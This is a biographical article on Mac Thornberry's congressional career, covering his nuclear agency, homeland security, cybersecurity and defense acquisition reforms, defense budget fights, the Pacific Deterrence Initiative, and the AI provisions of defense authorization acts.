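# Mac Thornberry: Texas congressman, House Armed Services chairman and advocate of defense innovation

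## Early career and first twenty years in Congress, 1958–2014

William McClellan "Mac" Thornberry (born July 15, 1958) is an American politician who represented the Texas Panhandle in the US House of Representatives from 1995 to 2021. A Republican, he chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019 and was then its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, for two years. He is important to US defense technology policy because he led a series of changes to how the military buys equipment and has since pressed the Pentagon to adopt artificial intelligence faster. In his two decades in Congress before becoming chairman, he worked on less visible subjects, mainly the management of the nuclear weapons complex, homeland security and the defense of computer networks.

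### From Clarendon to Congress

Thornberry grew up on his family's cattle ranch near Clarendon, east of Amarillo. He earned a history degree from Texas Tech University in 1980 and a law degree from the University of Texas in 1983. He then worked for two Texas Republicans in the House, first as a legislative aide to Tom Loeffler and later as chief of staff to Larry Combest. At the end of the Reagan administration he was deputy assistant secretary of state for legislative affairs. In 1989 he went home to practice law in Amarillo and help run the ranch.

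In 1994 Thornberry ran against Bill Sarpalius, the Democratic incumbent, and attacked him for supporting President Clinton's 1993 budget, which raised taxes. Thornberry won by 79,466 votes (55.42 percent) to 63,923 (44.58 percent), according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Election Results*. Although it was a Republican year nationally, The Texas Observer's *Political Intelligence* (1994) noted that he drew only about 2,000 more votes than the Republican who lost to Sarpalius in 1992. The Democratic vote, however, fell by nearly half.

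Thornberry never had another close general election, winning about two thirds of the vote or more each time, and in some years no Democrat ran. By 2013 the Cook Partisan Voting Index, which compares each district's presidential vote with the nation's, ranked his district the most Republican in the country.

### What the committee does

Thornberry sat on the Armed Services Committee for his whole career in the House and on the Intelligence Committee for 14 of those years, according to his biography at Booz Allen, a defense contractor whose board he later joined. The Armed Services Committee oversees the Pentagon and part of the Department of Energy, which builds the country's nuclear weapons. Its main product is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law named for the fiscal year it covers. The act sets defense policy and recommends a funding level for each program. Congress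 can use it to raise military pay, create or abolish an office, or rewrite the rules for contracts.

The money for programs in a defense authorization act comes from a separate appropriations act, which a different committee writes. The V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft that Bell Helicopter assembled in Amarillo, needed both. The authorization act for fiscal 2000 included $990.4 million for 12 Ospreys and $182.9 million for further development, as Representative Martin Frost told the House in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1999).

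A member of the House Armed Services Committee has more say over how the government is organized than over what it spends, and Thornberry's early projects were reorganizations.

### The nuclear weapons agency

Thornberry traces his interest in military reform to his reading of history. In Scale AI's 2021 interview *Building a Framework to Accelerate the Adoption of AI for National Security*, he said that successful militaries find it hard to change, while those that lose a war have a reason to reform before the next one. For him, this raised the problem of how a country that keeps winning can make itself change.

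Thornberry's first attempt at reorganization began in 1995, when he started campaigning to put the whole nuclear weapons complex under one semi-autonomous agency. The complex includes Pantex, a plant in his district near Amarillo where workers assemble nuclear weapons. Almost nobody took up the idea until 1999, when a House select committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US thermonuclear weapons. A presidential advisory board under former Senator Warren Rudman then issued a report calling the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" unable to reform itself. The board proposed either a fully independent agency or a semi-autonomous one inside the department. Congress chose the second option and created the National Nuclear Security Administration in the NDAA for fiscal 2000.

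The design was meant to shorten the chain of command. The secretary of energy kept overall control of the new agency but could delegate that control only to the deputy secretary. The agency's employees and contractors answered to its administrator, and other Energy Department officials could not give them orders.

Opponents objected to both the procedure and the substance. Representative John Dingell complained that negotiators had added the reorganization while reconciling the House and Senate bills, after shutting out members of other committees who had a right to take part. Forty-six state attorneys general warned that it could weaken state power over the cleanup of weapons sites. Edward Markey compared the new body to the old Atomic Energy Commission, which had concealed pollution and radiation experiments on people. John Spratt, who liked most of the bill, objected that it set up two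 counterintelligence offices with overlapping duties and did not make clear which had authority over the other. The leaders of the Armed Services Committee replied that the text changed no environmental law. The Senate approved the bill 93 to 5 (Saldarini, 1999, *Congress creates new nuclear security agency*), while Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said he would ask for a veto. Clinton signed it on October 5, 1999.

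Thornberry deserves part of the credit for the reform. *Rep. Mac Thornberry* (2004), a profile in Government Executive, reports that he was struggling to reform the department's security bureaucracy before the espionage scandal that finally broke the deadlock. But the votes came because of the scandal, and the immediate model for the reform came from Rudman's board.

Congress approved the agency Thornberry wanted within five years of his arrival. Floyd Spence, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, put him in charge of a special panel to oversee the new law, with Ellen Tauscher of California as its senior Democrat. The Energy Department planned to have some of its officials, including its general counsel and its security and counterintelligence chiefs, hold the matching jobs in the new agency at the same time. Thornberry asked the Congressional Research Service, which does legal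 and policy analysis for members, whether the law allowed this. Its lawyers judged such appointments "plainly contrary to the letter and intent of the law." The panel's February 2000 report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000), urged the department to drop the plan and warned that its leaders still opposed the reform.

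### The homeland security bill

On March 21, 2001, almost six months before the September 11 attacks, Thornberry introduced a bill to create a National Homeland Security Agency. The *National Homeland Security Agency Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2001) opens with a finding that attacks on American soil, possibly with heavy casualties, were likely within the next quarter century. It would have moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard under one director, who would need Senate confirmation and advise the National Security Council. The bill also covered computer networks, which was less usual at the time. One of the agency's three directorates would have protected critical infrastructure from electronic and physical attack, taking over small offices from the Commerce Department and the FBI.

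The idea came from a bipartisan commission led by Rudman and another former senator, Gary Hart. "I just borrowed their proposal," Thornberry told Government Executive. In testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he said the bill left out the military's role at home and did not try to legislate a strategy. It addressed one weakness, the division of responsibility among dozens of agencies.

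The bill had one cosponsor before September 11, and a dozen more House members signed on within days of the attacks. President Bush at first preferred a coordinating office in the White House, but Thornberry doubted that its director could do much without a department's budget and powers. The administration came to support a department in 2002. The House passed the Homeland Security Act that July by 295 to 132, and The Clarendon Enterprise's *house okays plan for homeland security* (2002) credited the local congressman with a key role, in wording that seems to come from his press office. The new department combined 22 agencies, far more than he had proposed. By early 2004 he was telling Government Executive that the merger had gone too slowly and that too often the same old agencies were still working in isolation.

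### The cybersecurity subcommittee

The House set up a homeland security committee in 2003. That March the committee formed five subcommittees (Route Fifty, *House homeland committee creates cybersecurity subcommittee*, 2003), and Thornberry became chairman of the one for cybersecurity, science, and research and development.

In the 2021 Scale AI interview, he said that this job and his study of history had shaped his later work. The job showed him what private companies were doing, he said, and that "the government alone was not going to do what needed to be done." The record from the time supports this account, though hindsight and the setting, a technology company's event, may have colored it. On July 15, 2003, he brought in witnesses from Microsoft, Sun Microsystems, Dell, Equinix, AT&T and AOL. The House Select Committee on Homeland Security's *Industry Speaks on Cybersecurity* (2004),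 the transcript of that hearing, records him telling them at the outset that the country would not succeed without a partnership with industry.

Philip Reitinger of Microsoft told the subcommittee that the company had stopped all 8,500 Windows developers from writing new code so that they could look for security flaws. The work took more than two months, cost an estimated $200 million and delayed a major product. Reitinger wanted the government to fund research, buy secure products and share information about threats as well as collect it. Zoe Lofgren of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the harder question of which benchmarks companies should meet, how anyone would check, and what "carrot and stick" to use.

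### The 2011 task force

Lofgren's problem was still unsolved when Republicans won back the House in 2010. John Boehner, the incoming speaker, asked Thornberry to lead the party's work on cybersecurity. Rival committees had long fought over jurisdiction in that field, according to Federal News Network's *Boehner taps Thornberry to lead cybersecurity initiative*. On June 24, 2011, House leaders gave him a task force of 12 Republicans from nine committees. It was to advise them on incentives for critical infrastructure, information sharing, outdated laws and the government's legal authorities. It also had until October to assess a 52-page White House proposal on which House Republicans had yet to take a position, according to Nextgov's *New House GOP task force to weigh Obama cyber proposal by Oct* (2011).

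In *Statement of Rep. Mac Thornberry* (2011), Thornberry told a House subcommittee that the task force was meant to give the standing committees a framework and would not write bills itself. He reduced its long list of recommendations to two main ones, each aimed at a different kind of attack.

Most cyberattacks were crude, and by one estimate, basic precautions such as installing software updates would eliminate 85 percent of the threat. The House Republican Cybersecurity Task Force wanted Congress to encourage those precautions with voluntary incentives. For example, a company that adopted agreed security standards might get some protection from lawsuits or a tax credit for its spending on network security.

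To stop better-equipped attackers, often foreign states, the task force proposed a clearinghouse outside government, because intelligence agencies held information about these attackers that companies lacked. Agencies would contribute classified "signatures," the patterns that identify known attacks, and companies would add what they had seen on their own networks. Internet providers could then use the combined information to block attacks before they reached their targets. The clearinghouse would remove Americans' sensitive personal information before passing anything back to the government, and a privacy board would audit what it sent. A Pentagon pilot program with defense contractors had already tried a version of this. To extend it, Congress would have to loosen communications laws, limit participants' liability and perhaps grant an exemption from antitrust law.

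The task force distrusted direct regulation, arguing that a mandated technical fix "will be outdated by the time it is written," but it also reported advice that the free market alone might not produce enough security. It settled on allowing narrow new rules for industries that were already closely regulated, such as nuclear power, electricity and water treatment, with existing regulators in charge. Insurance Journal (2011) read the report as a rejection of the single comprehensive bill that Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, was overseeing in the Senate.

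Federal agencies had passed their required security reviews despite very poor security, so the task force also recommended replacing checklists with continuous automated monitoring. It urged the government to use its buying power to create a market for more secure products, an early sign of Thornberry's interest in purchasing rules, which he would pursue as chairman. It left the hardest issues open, including whether the government must defend a private company against a foreign state and what part the military should play.

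The House passed cybersecurity legislation in 2012, but the Senate acted on none of it. Senate leaders had favored most of the White House plan, so the two chambers had begun with different approaches. Thornberry wrote that year in a column for Federal News Radio that an information-sharing law would be only a beginning, and that Congress would still have to decide whether some industries needed a regulatory push. Congress did not enact a general law on sharing cyber threat information until December 2015.

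### Smith-Mundt and the vice chairmanship

Thornberry's Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2012 became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2013. It allowed the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, then responsible for Voice of America, to make material they had produced for foreign audiences available in the United States on request. The act kept a ban on using the two agencies' funds to influence American public opinion and did not apply to any other agency, including the Pentagon, though critics often describe it as having legalized government propaganda aimed at Americans.

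When the top Republican seat on the House Armed Services Committee came open in 2009, with Democrats in the majority, Thornberry ran for it and lost to Buck McKeon of California, who had more seniority. McKeon became chairman in 2011, with Thornberry as his vice chairman. In 2013 Thornberry took charge of a long-term effort to reform how the Pentagon buys weapons and technology, and in January 2015 he succeeded McKeon as chairman.

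## Chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, 2015–2018

As chairman, Thornberry used each year's NDAA to change acquisition, the process by which the military decides what it needs, develops it and buys it. He wanted taxpayers to get more for their money, but he cared more about speed. He explained why at a hearing on April 17, 2018, the day he released his reform proposals for the fiscal 2019 act.

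### Why the Pentagon buys slowly

Thornberry argued that winning militaries are slow to change, and warned that the United States might become a victim of its own success. In his opening statement, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), he quoted a writer on the period between the world wars as saying that "Military losers are intellectual radicals." In a 2021 interview with Scale AI, he said that the American victory in the Gulf War had shocked China into changing its military, while decades of success had made Americans forget some basic truths. He also paraphrased the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart as saying that armies always lag behind new technology and that what happens during the lag decides the fate of nations.

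This is a rule of thumb based on a few famous cases, such as Germany's Blitzkrieg, and it doesn't explain what slows a successful military down. The two witnesses at the hearing gave specific reasons.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon whose members had visited more than 100 sites. On a minesweeper, Schmidt met a sailor who spent eight hours a day watching a computer screen for mines. The sailor was delighted that the computer had just moved from Windows 95 to Windows XP, which dated from 2001. Department policy called for Windows 10, but Schmidt could find nobody in the chain of command who could fix the problem. A new-generation aircraft had entered service with an outdated processor, and the replacement processor, expected around 2024, would be outdated too. On one base, 20 officers oversaw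 two programmers, one of whom was about to leave for another post.

Schmidt blamed the rules rather than the people. The Pentagon bought software the way it bought hardware. Officials wrote a specification, waited for a contractor to meet it and then considered the job finished. Once they had certified a weapon system, nobody could change it. Commercial software teams release an early version, learn from its faults and keep improving it. He said that someone writing a specification in 2001 for the smartphone of 2018 would have had none of its technology to work with.

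Michael Griffin, a former NASA administrator, had become under secretary of defense for research and engineering two months earlier. He told the committee that hardware needs the same approach. Engineers build a prototype, find where it breaks and fix it, then write requirements for the production version only after the prototype works. The Pentagon writes the requirements first. Schmidt conceded that this order sounds sensible, since the government knows in advance what it will get and what it will pay. But the cycle had stretched to 10 or even 15 years, and Griffin said that by then the military no longer wants the product.

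Thornberry asked whether the system also kept out small companies. He had heard that the Small Business Innovation Research program, which gives such firms early funding, spent a lot of money on projects that the military rarely bought. Neither witness had figures on the program, but both agreed that small companies faced a barrier. Griffin, who had run a small contractor a year before, said that many such firms lack the accounting systems that Pentagon auditors demand. He argued that the government tries so hard to account for every penny that it makes a larger mistake by shutting out the firms with the best ideas.

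It was less clear how much of this Congress could fix. Griffin described a four-star general who wanted to buy a few drones, let his people break some of them and work out a defense against a swarm. Neither man had the power to send money to the general's team. Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, asked which law stood in the way, so that the committee could repeal it. Griffin answered that no law did, but that officials presume they may not do anything without documented permission. He added that he could spend only money that Congress had authorized and appropriated for that purpose. Repealing a statute would not change the officials' presumption, which was a habit inside the executive branch. The spending restriction was partly the work of Congress, and the appropriations committees had as much to do with it as Thornberry's committee did.

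### Changes to acquisition law

Thornberry and John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, both pursued reform in these years, and their committees negotiated the final text of each act.

The NDAA for fiscal 2016, the first of Thornberry's chairmanship, created a faster route for building prototypes and fielding new equipment. The Pentagon calls it the middle tier of acquisition, and a program that uses it has five years to finish.

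The general's problem with drones shows how the two routes differ. Suppose the Army wants a defense against swarms. On the conventional route, it first writes detailed requirements, such as how many drones the system must stop and at what distance. Officials approve them, the Pentagon requests money, and Congress votes on the request. A contractor then designs a system, and testers check it against the original requirements. If this takes 12 years, the system will be designed to stop drones that enemies no longer use.

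If the Army used the faster route as its supporters intend, it would start from the general need, adapt equipment that already works, test it against real drones and give troops a basic version within five years. It would then improve that version as the threat changed. The gain depends on adapting existing equipment, because if the Army must first invent a new kind of sensor, a five-year limit does not make the invention come sooner.

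Even simple equipment could take a long time to buy through the old process. Scott reminded the witnesses that the Army had needed 10 years to buy a new pistol and could not explain why.

In the NDAA for fiscal 2017, Congress replaced the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics with two under secretaries, one for research and engineering, the post Griffin took, and one for acquisition and sustainment. Thornberry described the research post as the Pentagon's "primary driver of innovation." Schmidt approved of the split and thought it had brought in a good team.

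Griffin was more reserved about the powers the law had given him. When Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, asked about his broad new powers, Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee that they were mostly powers "to offer advice." He had little authority to order anyone to start or stop a project and would have to rely on persuasion. He had been in office for only eight weeks, but he was describing the terms of the job, not his success in it. Congress had made him responsible for innovation but left others in control of the programs and their money. Griffin's own remedy was to remove process, and he recalled telling Thornberry in private that the country could not keep both its preeminence and its procedures.

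### What the reforms achieved

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs every year. Eight years after the hearing, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported that new capabilities took an average of more than 12 years to deliver, longer than the year before. GAO expects the figure to rise further because several programs have postponed important steps without changing their delivery dates.

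That average is a poor test of Thornberry's work because it reflects the largest conventional programs, and some of those GAO reviewed, including the Ford-class aircraft carrier and the Zumwalt-class destroyer, began long before he became chairman. The record of the faster route is better evidence, and it is mixed at best. The Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion in 23 of the most expensive programs now on it. But of 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology, meaning important components still needed development. Nine programs that started with several immature technologies made limited progress on them. Some programs have reached the end of the route without producing anything troops could use.

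GAO had found much the same in 2025, when it reported that programs on the faster route were spending their time developing immature technology. It attributed this to Pentagon policy, which does not clearly require programs to have mature technology when they enter. GAO recommended that the Pentagon either require this or develop the unproven parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. This is compatible with Griffin's advice to build and break things early, because such experiments belong before the five-year period begins. The Pentagon has often tried to do them during it.

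Few programs have adopted the other half of the idea either, delivering a basic version first and improving it later. Most programs also told GAO that they were short of acquisition staff and were not replacing people who left. A separate GAO report, *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), concluded that the costliest programs had wasted billions of dollars since 1990 while often failing to deliver anything usable. It cited the Army's augmented-reality headgear as one example.

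This record shows that a legal shortcut was not enough to make large programs fast, though it does not show that the military would have done better without the new law. Congress and the White House evidently also thought the shortcut was not enough. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to draw up plans for reforming acquisition. Shane (2025), in *Bipartisan House proposal aims to speed up defense acquisition work*, reported that two leaders of the House Armed Services Committee introduced the SPEED Act in June to simplify the process and get equipment to troops sooner. They were Rogers, who had questioned Griffin about his powers in 2018 and was now chairman, and Adam Smith, the senior Democrat. Congress included further acquisition reform in the NDAA for fiscal 2026. GAO attributes the need for another round largely to the Pentagon's struggle to carry out the earlier reforms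 and its return to slow development in a fixed sequence of steps.

### The case for more spending

Thornberry wanted a larger and faster defense budget. When he became chairman, the Budget Control Act of 2011 still capped annual military spending, and he set out to remove the caps. To get a deal, he left every option open, including tax increases, although he had first won his seat by attacking a tax increase. He also wanted Congress to stop putting money into Overseas Contingency Operations, a separate war account that did not count against the caps.

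His reason was that the United States had to keep its military primacy, with forces stationed around the world to stop threats before they grew. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors a smaller military role abroad, replied early in his chairmanship that he had not faced the cost. The Budget Control Act allowed the Pentagon an average of $496 billion a year in 2015 dollars, already more than the Cold War average of $458 billion, and Cato believed primacy would cost far more. Thornberry had declined to name a minimum below which spending would be unsafe, so nobody could tell how much he was asking for. Cato also doubted that the world had become as dangerous as he believed. He had said that for two centuries nobody could conceive of the Capitol burning again, and Cato pointed out that Cold War leaders had faced the possibility of losing all of Washington to Soviet missiles.

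The dollar comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economy was much larger than during the Cold War and could more easily afford a bigger military budget. The objection about the missing figure is harder to answer, since it is difficult to weigh a strategy against anything else without knowing its cost.

Thornberry made his fullest case the following year in *Preserving Primacy*, a Foreign Affairs article written with the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich. Thornberry and Krepinevich (2016) argued that hostile powers were trying to overturn the international order in three regions vital to the United States. Russia had seized Crimea and was waging a proxy war in eastern Ukraine. China was building bases on disputed islands and buying weapons designed to threaten American forces in the western Pacific. The third region was the Persian Gulf. Both men thought the Obama administration's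 warnings and sanctions had deterred nobody.

They wrote that the next president needed a strategy that stated its goals, accounted for available resources and explained how to use them. The main goal was an old one, to keep any hostile state from dominating a key region. *Preserving Primacy* added access to the "global commons," the seas and other spaces that no country owns, and promised to secure both "without bankrupting the country."

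Brands and Edelman (2016) judged that American forces were still far superior to those of any single rival but were becoming "dangerously insufficient" for the country's strategy. Even the Cato Institute accepted that the military lacked the resources for its mission, but it wanted to shrink the mission by making wealthy allies defend themselves, whereas Thornberry wanted to raise the budget. In February 2018, Congress moved toward Thornberry's position by raising the spending limits for two years.

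### The AI Commission

Artificial intelligence came up repeatedly at the April 2018 hearing. Schmidt noted that China had announced that it intended to lead the world in the field by 2030. Griffin said he had heard, but could not verify, that the Pentagon had 592 separate AI projects. He said they needed more focus, which the department planned to provide through an AI center. Schmidt warned that the Pentagon had a great deal of data but stored much of it badly or not at all, which made it useless for training AI systems.

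Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, saw a deeper problem in private companies' lead in AI, since the government had controlled the development of the atomic bomb and the space program. Some of these companies were also reluctant to help the government. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, asked about Google employees' objections to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Schmidt, still an adviser to Google's parent company, said his two roles had kept him out of the matter.

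Stefanik had already introduced a bill, on March 20, 2018, to set up an independent commission that would advise Congress on AI and national security. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits*, she said the commission would review advances in the field, identify the country's needs and recommend a direction. The bill had eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, according to ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). It went to several committees, including those for foreign affairs, science and education, and got no further than their subcommittees. The Senate version, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), followed in May and defined AI broadly enough to cover any artificial system that can learn from experience and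 improve when given data.

Stefanik and James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed the commission as an amendment to the defense bill, which offered a way to bypass the other committees. A statement in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee* credits the two with creating the commission, but in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Langevin credited the whole committee.

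Thornberry chaired that committee and led the bill through the House. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) shows that on May 24 he offered 17 amendments by other members as a single package. One required a study of how to recruit students trained in AI, and another dealt with soil samples along a wastewater line in San Antonio. A chairman in this position decides much of what goes into a bill, though most of the ideas come from others. The commission was Stefanik's idea, and Thornberry's support got it into a bill that Congress passes every year.

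President Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018. Section 1051 required the commission to study how the country could develop AI, machine learning and similar technologies to meet the full range of its security and military needs, and to report to the president and Congress. Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, put its first-year funding at $10 million. Section 238 separately required the secretary of defense to write a strategic plan for AI and coordinate the department's projects, according to CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018).

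The act placed the commission in the executive branch but let members of Congress choose 12 of its 15 commissioners. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the commission but objected that this arrangement violated the Constitution's separation of powers. He said his administration would treat the commission as an independent body outside the executive branch.

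In the Scale AI interview, Thornberry explained why he had wanted a commission. He said the technology was "galloping ahead" while law and policy lagged well behind, and Congress needed knowledgeable people to explain where AI was going and what legal questions it would raise. He was also watching China, which was heavily emphasizing AI. Because private companies led the field, he wanted the review to come from outside government. He admitted that Congress sets up too many commissions and that this one had depended partly on luck, since so many different people chose its members. Schmidt became its chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, its vice chairman.

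## Ranking member and the 2021 defense act, 2019–January 2021

Democrats won the House in November 2018, and in January 2019 Adam Smith of Washington became chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Thornberry took Smith's old post as ranking member.

### What the minority can do

A ranking member has a staff, a part in the negotiations with the Senate and a share of the debate, but he cannot schedule hearings, write the first draft of the NDAA or choose which amendments reach the House floor. For the fiscal 2020 bill, the House Committee on Rules' *House Report 116-143* (2019) set aside one hour of general debate, split equally between the chair and the ranking member. The minority could also offer a motion to recommit, a last chance to change the bill before the House voted on it.

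In a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2019), Rob Woodall of Georgia, a Republican on the Rules Committee, tried to get a vote on Thornberry's amendment to bar the Pentagon from contracting with subsidiaries of companies controlled by the Chinese government or Communist Party. That required the House to reject the Democrats' plan for the debate, which it did not do. The committee, which sets the terms of debate, had nine members from the majority and four from the minority, and Woodall said of the result, "you lose, and you lose a lot." He also complained that the plan allowed five times as many Democratic amendments as Republican ones. Jim McGovern, the committee's chairman, answered that it allowed 441 amendments in all, which he believed was a record for any bill.

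### The fight over the 2020 bill

LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* lists both Smith and Thornberry as sponsors, and Smith said their staffs had worked on the bill together for six months. The committee approved it 33 to 24 in June 2019, but Elise Stefanik and Don Bacon were the only Republicans to vote for it, according to The Washington Times (2019).

Thornberry objected to the bill's policies and funding, saying it "turns back vital investments in nuclear modernization," spends too little on critical technologies, and puts the recovery of military readiness at risk. The Ripon Advance reported that he also opposed a ban on construction projects at the Mexican border, limits on military missions there, and provisions he saw as an indirect way to close the detention center at Guantanamo Bay.

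The committee had authorized $733 billion, and later additions had brought the total to about $737 billion. On July 12 Thornberry offered a motion to recommit that would have added $1.6 billion for readiness, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019). The money would have covered, among other things, repairs to F-15 fighters, of which he said only 59 percent could fly. The motion would also have restored about $309 million to the personnel account and raised military pay by 4 percent. He told the House that the new total of almost $740 billion was still not enough.

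Smith replied that Republicans would oppose any bill that Democrats wrote, and that they treated the Pentagon as the one place where more money was always the answer. Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat and Navy veteran, said no Republican had raised the pay issue in 21 hours of committee work on the bill. She and Smith pointed out that troops would already get a 3.1 percent raise, their largest in a decade. Thornberry answered that the bill did nothing to secure the raise, because an existing formula set the figure. The bill paid for the raise but did not change the formula.

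The motion failed 204 to 212, with 16 Democrats voting for it. It would have passed if five more had joined them. The House then passed the bill 220 to 197. Thornberry and every other Republican who voted opposed it, as did eight Democrats.

His motion would have raised the total by only about a third of 1 percent, and it did not change the provisions on Guantanamo and the border. The disagreement therefore seems to have been more about policy than money. The motion also helped Republicans by making Democrats vote on a pay raise.

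Thornberry had a second chance to influence the bill because the Republican Senate had passed its own version, by 86 to 8, and the two chambers had to agree on one text. When the talks opened, he said in a statement carried by Vote Smart that he hoped they would produce "a better bill for our troops." The final act became law on December 20, 2019.

### Retirement

On September 30, 2019, while those talks were under way, Thornberry announced that he would not run again in 2020. He was the sixth House Republican from Texas to announce his retirement before that election. House Republicans limit their committee leaders to three consecutive terms, so he was already due to give up the top seat in January 2021.

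On March 2, 2020, during his last year in Congress, Thornberry discussed the defense budget, congressional oversight of the Pentagon and threats to the United States with Michael O'Hanlon, a defense scholar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings's *Congress and defense policy* (2020) described him as an advocate of passing defense budgets on time. It credited him with helping to increase defense spending in the Trump years and with advancing the "Third Offset," an Obama-era effort to make the American military more competitive. Robert Work, later vice chairman of the AI Commission, had worked on that strategy at the Pentagon.

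### A fund to deter China

Six weeks after the Brookings event, Thornberry proposed an Indo-Pacific Deterrence Initiative, modeled on a program for Europe that the United States had started in 2014 in response to Russia. In a statement quoted in The Hill's *Key Republican proposes $6B to counter China in Indo-Pacific*, he said that officials and commanders from both parties had for years called the Indo-Pacific the country's most important region, and that it was time "to put our money where our mouth is."

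Thornberry's draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Indo-Pacific Deterrence Initiative* (2020), sought $6.0895 billion for fiscal 2021. It included $77 million for missile defenses on Guam, $162 million for a radar in Hawaii, $497 million for ships to carry and store supplies, and at least $819 million for munitions reserved for the region. More than $2 billion would have gone to construction, land and housing. The draft would also have let the regional command run a social media operation against hostile propaganda.

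The draft also required the Pentagon to show each year what it planned to spend on the initiative and to report what it had done. Congress had already authorized an Indo-Pacific Stability Initiative in the NDAA for fiscal 2018, when Thornberry was chairman, and asked for a multiyear plan. A detailed annual budget would make it easier to see whether the Pentagon was following through.

Breaking Defense's *Thornberry To Congress* (2020) reported that Admiral Philip Davidson, who led American forces in the region, had requested only $1.6 billion for that year. The gap may be smaller than it looks. According to the House Armed Services Republicans' *Fact Sheet* (2020), Thornberry's plan built on the president's budget request for the region and added needs that commanders and service secretaries had identified.

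Thornberry introduced the plan as a separate bill on April 23, 2020, but it did not get out of committee. The proposal continued because Smith also wanted a fund. Smith's version, in the committee's draft of the NDAA, totaled $3.6 billion and required the Pentagon to produce analyses before Congress authorized a larger presence in the Pacific, according to GovCon Wire.

Section 1251 of the NDAA for fiscal 2021 created the Pacific Deterrence Initiative. The Japan Times (2020) put it at $2.2 billion, a little over a third of what Thornberry had sought. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reported that Congress authorized $7.1 billion for the following year after changing much of the Pentagon's request, which lawmakers thought focused too heavily on weapons systems.

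Those two totals are hard to compare. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pacific Deterrence Initiative* (2024) calls the initiative a "set of defense priorities," so its size depends partly on which programs officials count. The annual accounting has continued, and in April 2026 the Department of War issued *Pacific Deterrence Initiative* (2026), a separate budget document for fiscal 2027.

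### AI in the 2021 act

In March 2020, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, issued its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) ahead of its final report so that Congress could use them in that year's bills. At a hearing that September, James Langevin told the House Armed Services Committee that the House version of the NDAA included 11 provisions based on those recommendations, most of them meant to strengthen the AI workforce. He said that he, Stefanik, Smith and Thornberry had all supported the package. Stefanik said that she and Langevin had sponsored the 11 amendments. Thornberry's role was therefore to support his colleagues' work, as it had been with the commission itself.

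*Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute that studies AI, describes the AI provisions in the final act. Five of them closely match proposals the commission made in March.

| Subject | What the commission proposed | What the act did |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Its director should report to the secretary of defense | Its director reports to the deputy secretary (section 232) |
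| Steering committee on emerging technology | Two top Pentagon officials and a senior intelligence official should lead it together | The secretary may create one, with a list of Pentagon officials as members, to last until October 2024 (section 236) |
| Hiring | Change the balance between personnel offices, hiring managers and leaders | The secretary must review the rules for hiring AI and software specialists directly and make leaders more responsible for results (section 1751) |
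| Responsible purchasing | Agencies should assess whether they have the resources and mix of expertise to buy AI responsibly | The secretary must assess whether the Pentagon can ensure that the AI it buys is ethically developed, and brief Congress (section 235) |
| Shared computing and data for researchers | A task force study and a pilot project | A task force to study whether it is feasible and draw up a plan (section 5106) |

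Congress weakened several of these. It made the steering committee optional and asked for a plan for the research resource but not the pilot. Only one of the five concerns hiring, although most of the House's 11 provisions dealt with the workforce. More of the workforce provisions may have survived, because Stanford HAI listed only provisions that mention AI, which would leave out broader personnel measures such as the commission's idea of testing recruits for computational thinking.

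The act's largest organizational changes were to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's central office for AI. The act moved the center from the department's chief information officer up to the deputy secretary. FedScoop's *Nearing passage, the NDAA is full of AI and cyber policy changes* described this move as the most notable of the bill's AI and cyber measures.

Section 808, reproduced in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, also required the secretary to give the center's director the contracting powers of an agency head for the center's own work. Michael Griffin had told the committee that his own office lacked this kind of direct power. The act also gave the center a board of outside advisers and required the secretary to find at least five uses for existing AI in management work such as auditing and personnel.

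The National AI Initiative Act, part of the same law, dealt mostly with civilian agencies. It created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and a committee of agencies to write a strategic plan within two years. An outside advisory committee would report on American competitiveness, and one of its subcommittees would advise the president on police use of AI, including bias and facial recognition. The National Science Foundation could set up research institutes with renewable five-year funding.

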